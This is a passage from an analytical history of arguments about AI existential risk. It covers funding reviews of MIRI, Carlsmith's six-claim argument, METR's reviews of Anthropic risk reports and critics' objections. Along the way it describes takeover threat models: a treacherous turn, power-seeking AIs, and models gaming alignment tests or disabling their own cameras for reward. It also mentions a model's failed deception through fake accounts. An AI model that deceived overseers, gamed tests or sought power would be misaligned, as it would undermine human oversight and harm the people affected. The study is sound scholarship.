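By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had decided that AI risk deserved a lot of money, but whether MIRI deserved it was a separate question. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate and set up an extensive review of five results from 2015 and 2016, which MIRI had picked as its best. The reviewers were outside academics and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano. The advisers were already familiar with the subject, and Christiano had developed a theory with MIRI at one of its workshops.

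The five results came from MIRI's Agent Foundations programme, which studied ideal reasoning in the abstract. One of its problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Ordinary probability theory offers little help because it assumes a perfect reasoner, who would already know whether the trillionth digit of π is 7. A real reasoner has to start by giving that a probability of about one in ten. MIRI believed that nobody could make a superintelligence reliably safe without understanding reasoning at this level.

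Open Philanthropy's summary of its advisers' discussion was harsh, comparing all the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made limited progress and had less potential to reduce the risk than other research it could fund. The advisers also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Ten years into that period, deep learning has already produced systems that do a growing share of AI research, so the advisers' judgment has held up well.

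Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It credited MIRI as one of the first to describe the problem of giving an AI the right values, hoped its research would improve, and wanted more people working on the subject from different directions.

In MIRI's published response (2016), its executive director, Nate Soares, called the criticisms reasonable. He either agreed with them or thought that settling them would take a longer conversation. His written predictions of the reviewers' objections had been mostly right. He wrote that if reviewers had missed the point of a result, MIRI might have explained it poorly, or its importance might be hard to see from the papers alone. MIRI continued the programme. Its staff still doubted that anyone could make advanced AI safe with the machine learning of the day and no better theory.

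A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that one reason was a very positive review from an outstanding machine-learning researcher. The reviewer had read MIRI's work on logical induction, published shortly after the first grant. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved statements the way a market sets prices, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Open Philanthropy had also made larger grants to other groups by then, and worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further $2,652,500 to MIRI over two years.

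The 2016 reviewers influenced how much MIRI received that year. But MIRI's funding then grew even though the agenda they had criticised hadn't changed, and one enthusiastic expert seems to have influenced Open Philanthropy more than several doubtful ones. Open Philanthropy had a defensible reason for this. It was looking for research that might matter enormously, and it accepted that most of what it funded would not. MIRI had little reason to think that its funding depended on answering the criticism.

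### An argument in six steps

Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Institute's case was too vague to refute. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith avoided this problem by dividing the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
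|---|---|
| People will be able to build capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This will go as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
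| That outcome will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six claims gives about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and alignment researchers to review the report and supply their own figures, and Carlsmith published the reviews together. Soares put the total above 75%, while Thorstad put it well below one in a million. The reviewers had read the same text and accepted the same definitions, so a gap that wide came from disagreement about the world, not from vagueness. Because the report listed its claims separately, readers could see where the reviewers disagreed.

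The review did not bring Carlsmith and his reviewers into agreement. Soares thought that multiplying separate probabilities makes disaster look less likely than it is, because the claims may all be true for the same underlying reasons. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, which moved him further from the sceptics among his reviewers.

Open Philanthropy also had economists review Davidson's growth report, but its nanotechnology inquiry produced only conversations, which left the differences between the experts' definitions unresolved. Detailed reviews work best on a document that makes specific claims.

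### METR and Anthropic

AI companies now publish such documents themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in a series of numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

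METR has got more text changed than Open Philanthropy did, although it has no grant to offer or withhold. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts and unpublished evidence, and both the report and the review changed as a result. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the public version to be closer to the second. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned revisions. Karnofsky and the academics who read MIRI's papers also had specific objections, but METR had more effect because it could raise its objections while the text could still be changed, with a company that had committed to outside review. The changes were to how Anthropic supported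 its conclusions, and Anthropic still concluded that the risk was low.

The October review was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

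Karnofsky at first doubted the Institute's conclusion partly because its arguments were poor. METR, by contrast, rejected much of Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion for a reason of its own. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and if better evidence doesn't replace it, the same review in a year or two could reach the opposite conclusion.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought that outsiders still had too little to check. She wrote that companies rarely make standard claims about risk that a reviewer could show to be false, and that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests.

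More access does not entirely solve this. For two reviews in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but other scientists can't check most of the evidence behind them.

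## How did the case for AI risk change, and did the critics cause it?

Outside reviewers changed few minds about the danger, but the written case for AI risk changed a great deal between 2008 and 2025. Later versions mostly do not depend on a sudden jump in ability, a single dominant machine or new physical technology. Critics had attacked all three premises early on, but the attack on sudden jumps had little visible effect until people inside the field restated it. Deep learning did more than any critic to change what proponents said about an AI's goals.

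### Five versions of the argument

In their 2010 summary of the Singularity Institute's case, Yudkowsky and colleagues described AIs that maximise some goal and have other uses for the resources people need to live. They thought the first AI to match people at AI research might reach superintelligence before anyone could develop adequate safety measures. One reason was that if the right software came late, there might already be enough computers to run many fast copies of it. They hoped to choose a safe goal in advance and guarantee that it would survive a million changes to the AI's own code.

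Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his main scenario, one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, then pursues its real goal once it is strong. He called this change the treacherous turn.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left out superintelligence and described what could go wrong with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras. It might throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking who owns things, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket to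 see what happens. Behavior that is safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory. Researchers could study all five problems on existing machines. But the paper argued only that AI could cause accidents, and the six researchers found the risk of large ones hard to judge.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, returned to the larger danger but put less weight on a sudden jump. His argument concerns AIs with three properties. They outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as science or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them.

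Carlsmith also explained why anyone would release an unsafe system. Obvious failures tend to keep a product off the market, since a cleaning robot that killed cats wouldn't sell. He worried more about systems that behave well enough to be useful. Their owners collect the profit while everyone else shares the risk, and a careful company may lose to a hasty one. Many such systems could together disempower humanity even if none could do it alone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restated part of his argument as the testable claim that some AIs will know whether they are in training or in use.

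In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that companies grow AIs rather than design them, and that nobody can read an AI's motives from the numbers that training produces. They compared training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave us a taste for sugar that we now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. They expected a superintelligence to want similarly strange things, to have no use for people, and to win any conflict with them. They also argued that humanity gets only one try, because researchers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over. They wanted governments to ban the technology worldwide.

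| Version | Needs a sudden jump? | Needs one dominant system? | What kind of goals? | Needs new physical technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2008–2010 | Expects one | Often assumes one | A goal that the AI maximises | No, though Yudkowsky favoured nanotechnology |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes, in the main scenario | Yes, in the main scenario | A final goal | No, but it would help the AI |
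| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | No | No | A reward that designers specify | No |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | No | No | Objectives that guide plans | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It*, 2025 | Only for the claim that there is one try | No | Drives that training produces by accident | No |

### Doubts from inside the field

Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, produced some of the most careful criticism of his book. Adamczewski (2019) argued in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that the book's conclusion depends in three ways on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without one, a single AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, and some AIs would probably try to deceive people and fail before any succeeded.

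Adamczewski found that newer arguments no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace still worried that AIs with the wrong goals would gradually come to control the future. Other writers worried about criminals misusing AI, wars between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski thought these arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated people.

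His colleague Ben Garfinkel had raised similar doubts in the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Garfinkel pointed out that the classic stories describe an AI that first becomes very capable and then receives a goal. Machine learning roughly reverses this order, because the feedback that shapes a system's behaviour also makes it capable. He also doubted that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Engineers can't write down exactly what a face looks like or how to fly a helicopter, but they have trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters.

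He later criticised the use of instrumental convergence to predict what people will build. In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he observed that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰, and only one has every window closed. Airlines use that one anyway, because engineers don't choose at random. So even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, its makers might reliably choose one of the others. The comparison is fair, except that nobody can yet inspect a trained model's goals as easily as an engineer can see an open window.

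In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel gave the example of a robot that cares only about removing dust. He argued that its makers would notice the mistake before it had learned to open doors, let alone take over the world. A questioner objected that an AI might look safe until it became powerful. Garfinkel expected people to see some failed or minor deceptions first, as long as progress was gradual.

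Events have supported him on that point. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts in July 2026 were the kind of failed, non-catastrophic deception he had in mind. But a warning helps only if people can fix the problem. One alignment researcher, replying to Adamczewski's post, suggested that a misaligned AI might be hard to repair and still useful enough to keep. Carlsmith gives the same explanation for why companies would release one.

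In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reduced the argument to three steps: superhuman AIs will pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and the AIs will be able to get their way. She found gaps in all three.

For the first step, she imagined a house-cleaning program made of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy or trying to become more consistent. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways, so customers might prefer such AIs too. So far, though, companies have put great effort into building agents that work out for themselves how to complete long tasks, and this gap in the argument looks narrower than it did in 2022.

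Grace objected to the second step by disputing Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile", meaning that an AI with all but one of them could create a worthless future. An AI that didn't value avoiding boredom, for instance, might repeat one perfect moment forever. She answered that a face without a nose doesn't look human either, but programs trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A system that learns from examples makes smaller errors than a person listing human values from memory, who might forget boredom. This is a strong reply to the original claim, but it doesn't fully answer the newer worry, which she also mentioned, that an AI might learn what people want and only pretend to want it.

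On the third step, she noted that the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. She also argued that most goals give little reason to take over the world, because doing so is extremely difficult. For example, she wanted better romance in her own life, but world conquest was not the best way to get it. These are good objections to a scenario with one AI slightly above human level, but they are weaker against millions of copies working together.

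Finally, Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. If that is because corporations consist of people, she argued, then the case against AI should include that reason. She concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but saw no grounds for thinking disaster overwhelmingly likely. Her organisation, AI Impacts, later published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lists separate arguments with counterarguments to each.

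### Did beliefs change, or only the emphasis?

Several people denied that the case for AI risk had changed much. Carlsmith saw some drift, but wrote that for him and various others the main idea was still that advanced agents would be very powerful and, with the wrong objectives, might have reason to disempower people. He had never thought a sudden jump essential to that idea. Someone replying to Adamczewski argued that people worried about misuse had surely existed in 2010, and that by 2019 more of them had joined the same community. They added that one of the early worries, whether an AI's values would stay stable as it rewrote itself, had nothing to do with sudden growth.

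The Institute's 2010 summary supports this reading. There, Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned diminishing returns, AIs that imitate benevolence until they are strong, and arms races that favour the least careful competitor. They also suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. So writers who stressed these points ten years later did not invent them to rescue a failed argument.

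But some beliefs did change. Garfinkel found the classic arguments convincing when he first encountered them, but by 2020 he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century about tenfold, to between 0.1% and 1%. He remembered people wondering whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, because human-level AI might arrive before they finished. Over the next three years, he thought, the community had come to expect slower and smoother progress.

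Another researcher who had been at some of the same events remembered it differently. He recalled no one seriously making the point about doctorates, and thought most people who had formed a view by 2017 still held it. Neither man had survey data to support his account, and Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated and that the community's new views might be the mistaken ones. Those views were partly mistaken about timing. A student who started a doctorate in 2017 would have had time to finish it, but AI has since advanced much faster than people who expected a long wait had assumed.

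### Three possible causes

The dates rule out any simple story in which critics spoke and proponents promptly gave way.

| Disputed premise | Early criticism | What proponents did |
|---|---|---|
| One AI jumps suddenly ahead | Hanson, 1998 and 2008 | Christiano and Grace argued for gradual progress in 2018, and Carlsmith did not need a jump in 2021 |
| Nanotechnology gives an AI its power | Smalley, 2001; Jones, 2005 | The Institute left it out of its 2010 summary, but Yudkowsky still used it in 2022 |
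| Advanced AI will act as an agent | Karnofsky, 2012 | Bostrom defended the premise in 2014, and Carlsmith argued for it separately in 2021 |
| AI will maximise a single score | Rohin Shah, 2018; Drexler, 2019 | Carlsmith avoided relying on it in 2021 |

Outside criticism had its clearest effect through Karnofsky, a borderline outsider. Within two years, Bostrom answered his question about tools at length. Carlsmith later included a separate premise that people will have strong incentives to build agents. Proponents kept their conclusion but added a reason they had previously left out.

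Machine-learning critics also influenced how people wrote. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative and imprecise discussion, and credited the point to two critics, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. But few experts went beyond a general complaint. One supporter of work on AI risk wrote, "We have no good critics," in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to the 2018 talk. He thought researchers such as Andrew Ng and LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth answering in detail.

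Hanson did state the objection to sudden jumps in detail, but it still took about ten years to spread. Garfinkel credited Christiano's 2018 essay with changing many minds and saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. If he was right, the delay wasn't due to missing evidence. Readers may have accepted the point more easily from Christiano because he was a respected alignment researcher who shared their worry about AI. But his essay can't have started the change. The other researcher in the discussion recalled staff at leading organisations saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had already replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model".

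He suggested a different cause, the arrival of machine-learning researchers who tended to agree with Christiano. *Concrete Problems* is the best example, because most of its six writers had made their names in machine learning and they chose problems their colleagues would recognise. They were also familiar with the older discussion. Christiano was one of the six, and they thanked Karnofsky and a MIRI researcher, Jessica Taylor, for helpful conversations.

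Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that this explanation reverses cause and effect in some prominent cases. He had studied programming languages, another researcher named as a newcomer had worked on distributed computing, and Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all three had moved into machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. The man who had proposed the explanation accepted the correction but still thought more people with machine-learning backgrounds were joining.

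The success of deep learning doesn't explain the change of mind about sudden jumps well because, as Garfinkel noted, machine learning had already largely overtaken hand-written AI when *Superintelligence* came out. It explains much better why the premise about goals changed. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about an AI's motives because the way computer chips run code is almost perfectly predictable. Neural networks run on the same chips, but no programmer writes the part that contains the motives. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had made this their central reason for expecting disaster.

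MIRI's own explanation for its change of plan fits this. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and it did not credit its critics for the change.

### Repair or a fixed conclusion?

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. He compared this to a dashboard warning light, a sign that people may be reasoning towards a conclusion they already want.

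An argument that assumes less is harder to refute, so there can be good reason to move to weaker premises, but confidence should still change with the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives a sudden jump a 60% chance, and expects disaster half the time after a jump and 10% of the time after gradual progress. Her total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If critics persuade her that a jump has only a 20% chance, the total falls to 18%. To keep it at 34%, she would need a separate reason to triple her estimate of the danger from gradual progress.

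Garfinkel passes this test because he lost faith in the classic arguments and lowered his estimate of the risk. Carlsmith mostly passes too, because he gave each premise a probability, started with an overall estimate of about 5%, and published objections to his reasoning.

In 2010 the Institute denied that its job was "foretelling that it will go well or poorly". Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in the title of their book that it would go poorly, although their argument no longer depended on a seed AI or nanotechnology. They had once wanted to build a friendly superintelligence and now wanted to stop everyone from building one, so they hadn't simply protected an old conclusion. They also had a new reason, that nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network. But Garfinkel and Grace drew hope from the same technology, because it learns things that nobody can write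 down. Not knowing an AI's motives justifies serious worry, but it doesn't by itself justify near-certainty of disaster.

Their claim that humanity gets only one try also partly brings back the older assumption of a sudden jump. If AIs become dangerous gradually, people may see several failures they can survive before they face one they can't. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares need every method that worked on AIs too weak to take over to fail on AIs that can. That may be true, since a stronger AI has options that nobody could test on a weaker one, but it is a much more specific claim than the claim that training produces strange motives.

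Other writers have returned more openly to the premise of rapid progress. *The Problem*, a short statement of MIRI's recent case, still describes Good's intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such rapid progress would leave too little time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Proponents had found ways to argue without this premise when it looked weak, and some took it up again as AI began to do more AI research.

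## How insular was the field, and did that make its arguments worse?

Proponents mostly decided for themselves when a premise had become too weak to use, because few outsiders had examined it closely. The Singularity Institute published little that a chemist or an economist was likely to see, which probably helped some of its mistakes last. But isolation doesn't explain most of those mistakes. Kurzweil made similar ones even though he had a huge audience, and many scientists who dismissed the institute knew little about its arguments.

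It is easy to call a group insular, so the charge should rest on facts anyone can check: where the group publishes, who reviews, cites and funds its work, and whether objections reach the people making the claims. The Institute did badly on publication and review but rather better at hearing objections.

### Blog posts and summits

Around 2009, members of LessWrong planned a journal paper that would put the case for an intelligence explosion to academics. The draft, on LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, has an abstract, some notes and a pointer to the submission guidelines of Minds and Machines, a philosophy journal. It also lists 35 works to build the argument from. Yudkowsky wrote 20 of them, including 12 blog posts, most from his 2008 debate with Hanson. The list includes none of Hanson's replies and nothing by an economist who studies growth. Where the draft discusses evolution and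 errors in human judgment, its writers left reminders to find sources.

The same list includes the group's formal publications, such as Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and several papers that Carl Shulman, Kaj Sotala and others gave at 2009 conferences on computing and philosophy. These had to satisfy editors or organisers, but probably few of their readers knew the economics of research or the physics of computing. In 2012 Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon published the Institute's case as a chapter in an academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the editors printed a short reply by Hanson after it.

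The Institute had much better access to scientists than this record suggests. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and invited some of its most prominent doubters to speak. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke in 2006, Rodney Brooks in 2007, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in 2012. Other speakers included the neuroscientists Terrence Sejnowski and Christof Koch and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and through the event they met Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors.

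But the speakers mostly discussed their own research rather than reviewing the Institute's papers, and nobody at the Institute had to answer them in writing. Pinker spoke in 2012 about the decline of violence, so he and the Institute missed a good opportunity to argue about whether intelligence brings a drive for power. The Institute's advisers could have reviewed the papers, but most of them told Muehlhauser that nobody had ever asked. Its donors had little reason to insist on reviews either. Thiel, the largest, already supported the Institute's aims, and Karnofsky's 2012 critique was unusual because it came from someone who advised other people on where to give.

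### How nanotechnology shut Drexler out

Other people largely caused Drexler's isolation. MIT Technology Review described a Foresight Institute conference with about 300 registered attendees, including more than 120 from academic or government laboratories and roughly 40 from corporate research groups. The National Science Foundation had sponsored a forum there. Drexler did not make the most of this audience, using his lunchtime speech to savage his critics and dismiss past magazine articles about him as "attack pieces".

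In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) studied how he lost his place in the field he had made famous. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists, and read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from *Science*, 327 news stories and the records of 12 congressional hearings. They found that futurists had prepared the public and the government for nanotechnology by telling stories about it. Scientists then applied the popular name to many kinds of existing research on things 1 to 100 nanometres in size. After the US government launched a large research programme in 2000, the scientists' definition prevailed and the futurists became marginal.

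Using a famous name associated scientists with frightening stories about self-copying machines, so those who wanted public money had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler, whether or not his chemistry was right. Granqvist and Laurila treat his 2003 exchange with Smalley as a critical moment in that separation.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, compared the usual accounts of the exchange between Drexler and Smalley with what the two men and the magazine Chemical & Engineering News had each tried to achieve. They call such magazines "para-scientific media", meaning publications that depend on close ties to scientific journals but also address other kinds of reader. Their main finding is that the magazine recruited the two men to represent opposing positions and turned a complicated set of uncertainties into a choice between two views, which attracted readers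 and influenced research agendas.

Kaplan and Radin's account, though not meant to settle who was right about the chemistry, helps explain why so little attention went to the most useful position, which was that some reactions might work and somebody should test them. The National Research Council took roughly that position in 2006 and recommended paying for experiments. According to The New Atlantis, an American magazine, no federal research money then went to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, even for those first tests. *The Once & Future Nano King* (McCray, 2013) quotes Richard Jones saying in 2006 that Drexler's was "the name that can't be spoken in polite society".

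The technical case against Drexler's *Nanosystems*, like Yudkowsky's views on AI, appeared largely outside formal publications. Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a very comprehensive criticism of it. Much of the technical criticism was on Jones's blog, including Moriarty's own debate with Phoenix, and the argument had not changed significantly in the ten years since.

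### Forums, funders and friends

AI safety has grown far beyond the Institute, but people in the field still do much of their arguing on its own websites. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied four of the field's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, find the forums, choose a career based on what they read, and then read and write research for the same audience. In 2022, money from the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened this network until his company went bankrupt.

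Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety is convincing, but they deliberately said little about other communities. Their description therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, which also train their own students and read their own journals. A network like this makes it easier for a shared mistake to spread, but critics would still have to find the mistake separately.

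Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 magazine article, reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the transition to transformative AI. Coefficient Giving was also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed. METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, had hired people from the leading AI companies and from funding and recruiting groups with ties to effective altruism. METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic doesn't welcome, which is the kind of independence that matters most for a review. But its reviewers are hardly outsiders to the field, and they share many of Anthropic's assumptions about what the dangers are.

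David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The last reason is better than it sounds, because review takes about three months even at a fast conference, long enough for a new model to make the results out of date, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds have responded by posting papers before review.

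The other two reasons are harder to defend. Researchers who study language processing similarly complained, from outside the field, that newcomers trying to work out what happens inside neural networks often ignore academic venues and then reinvent existing methods. That wastes effort, though it doesn't make the results false.

### How errors survive

A group can become convinced of something false without anyone in it being careless. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how this can happen when an argument is long. People who are not persuaded drop out at various points, until the only ones who know the whole argument are those who accepted every step. Those who remain then notice that everyone who has really studied the question agrees with them.

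Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and at each step half of the remaining readers give up because they don't believe that step. About 31 people finish, all of them convinced. Everyone who has read the whole argument agrees with it, although 97% of those who started rejected one of its steps. This would happen whether or not the argument was sound, so the agreement of the 31 is very weak evidence for it.

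leplen had described one such step on LessWrong in 2013, when he warned that a materials scientist who came to the part about nanotechnology might stop reading. The people who leave at that point are the ones best able to correct it. A forecasting tournament in 2022 found a related error. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as make their own. Those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about its long-range risks, which is what one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who stayed.

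Shared sources cause trouble when each reader assumes that somebody else has checked them. The clearest case is Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which circulated for about two years before titotal looked for its source. A chemist reviewing "AGI Ruin" for a journal would probably have asked for a reference. Something similar may be happening in research on whether AI models scheme against people. A 2025 paper, quoted in Transformer, warns that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the alarming results, and compares this group to the researchers who convinced themselves in the 1970s that apes had learned language.

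A field's private vocabulary can make a weak step in an argument sound like a definition. In economics, "rational agent" means only that an agent's choices are consistent, but in many early arguments about AI it also suggested a machine that plans far ahead and gathers resources without limit. Readers who knew that a theorem supported the first meaning could easily accept the second. Shah and Drexler did not separate the two meanings in detail until 2018 and 2019.

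Weak steps in an argument are also harder to criticise when the argument is spread across many texts. Goertzel complained in 2010 that he had to assemble the Institute's case himself before he could dispute it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu still found "no standard argument to respond to". They were answering people who said that their company, Mechanize, would help to destroy the world, so they had an interest in finding the case vague. Their complaint is also weaker than Goertzel's, because Carlsmith's report had set out the argument in six numbered claims in 2021. But no single text represents every proponent's view, so a proponent can always tell a critic to read a different one.

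### What AI experts knew

The same selection affects critics. A researcher who finds the first step of the argument absurd never hears the later ones, and may keep believing that the whole case is based on films about killer robots.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how familiar AI experts were with AI safety concepts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 answers. Of these respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Those more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of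 the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the same data could arise if people who find the arguments convincing keep reading and the others stop. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey, and their answers alone would make the correlation more negative.

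Respondents could also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of them agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. 41% had never heard of a Markov random field or had only heard of it, though it is a standard tool in their own subject. Specialists in one part of AI often don't know the vocabulary of another, so the survey is better evidence that the safety literature hadn't reached them than that they had refused to read it.

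Field also gave each person a text that took less than five minutes to read. Some got a warning by Stuart Russell or another writer, and others got a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had caused it. A longer conversation might have a larger effect, and two other studies have tested that.

### Eighty hours of argument

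The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term forecasts. Over four months, they had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, so the tournament was a poor test of how AI researchers would judge the arguments.

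The next study was smaller and longer. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

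| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. The discussion caused little of even that small change. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out.

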